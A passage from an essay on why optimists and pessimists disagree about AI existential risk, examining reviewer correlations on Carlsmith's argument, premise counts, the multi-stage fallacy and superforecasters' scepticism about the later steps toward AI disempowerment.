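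The reviews of Carlsmith's argument give this view some support. If a common attitude shapes the answers, people who doubt one step should tend to doubt the others. Among the ten reviewers who gave figures for both alignment difficulty and disempowerment, the correlation between the two is 0.81. Without David Thorstad, who gave 0.1% and 0.5%, it is still 0.68. But ten people is a very small sample, and the shared cause could be something more specific than a common attitude, such as an expectation of fast takeoff.

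The podcast gives almost no support to the idea that optimists distrust pessimists' arguments because those arguments are much longer. Across all the AI topics that guests discussed, pessimistic conclusions rested on an average of 5.85 premises and optimistic ones on 5.47. If each premise independently had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all of them were true would be 54% for the average pessimistic conclusion and 56% for the average optimistic one.

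Optimists can point to the lack of precedents, which is a better reason. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, from Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, argues that we can't use the usual comparisons, such as animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that kill many people, to predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

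Pessimists can answer that breaking an argument into steps biases the final probability downwards. Soares calls this the multi-stage fallacy and argues that people forget to assume, when estimating each step, that the earlier ones have already happened, and that they avoid extreme probabilities even where these are justified. Soares gave the steps in a three-step version of Carlsmith's argument probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, and thought the resulting 77% was probably still too low.

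One pessimist in the 2023 study pointed out that the direction of the argument matters too. Someone who gives 60% to each of six steps towards catastrophe gets a 5% risk, but the same 60% for each of six things that must go right gives a 95% risk. *A model based approach to AI existential risk* reports a discussion whose participants agreed that Carlsmith's structure leans towards optimism, but didn't think that simply reversing it was the solution. Asking people to work through both versions would at least show how much of their estimate comes from the format.

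The superforecasters' answers are the best evidence against the idea that they distrust long arguments in general. They accepted the first three steps more readily than Carlsmith, who wrote the argument, and were far more doubtful than he was only about the last three. Those steps are the furthest from anything people have seen happen, so distrust may depend on how far an argument goes beyond experience rather than on its length. If so, more evidence that alignment is hard would do little to change these optimists' estimates, because they already think it probably is. Evidence that an AI could gain and keep power despite people trying to stop it would change their estimates much more.
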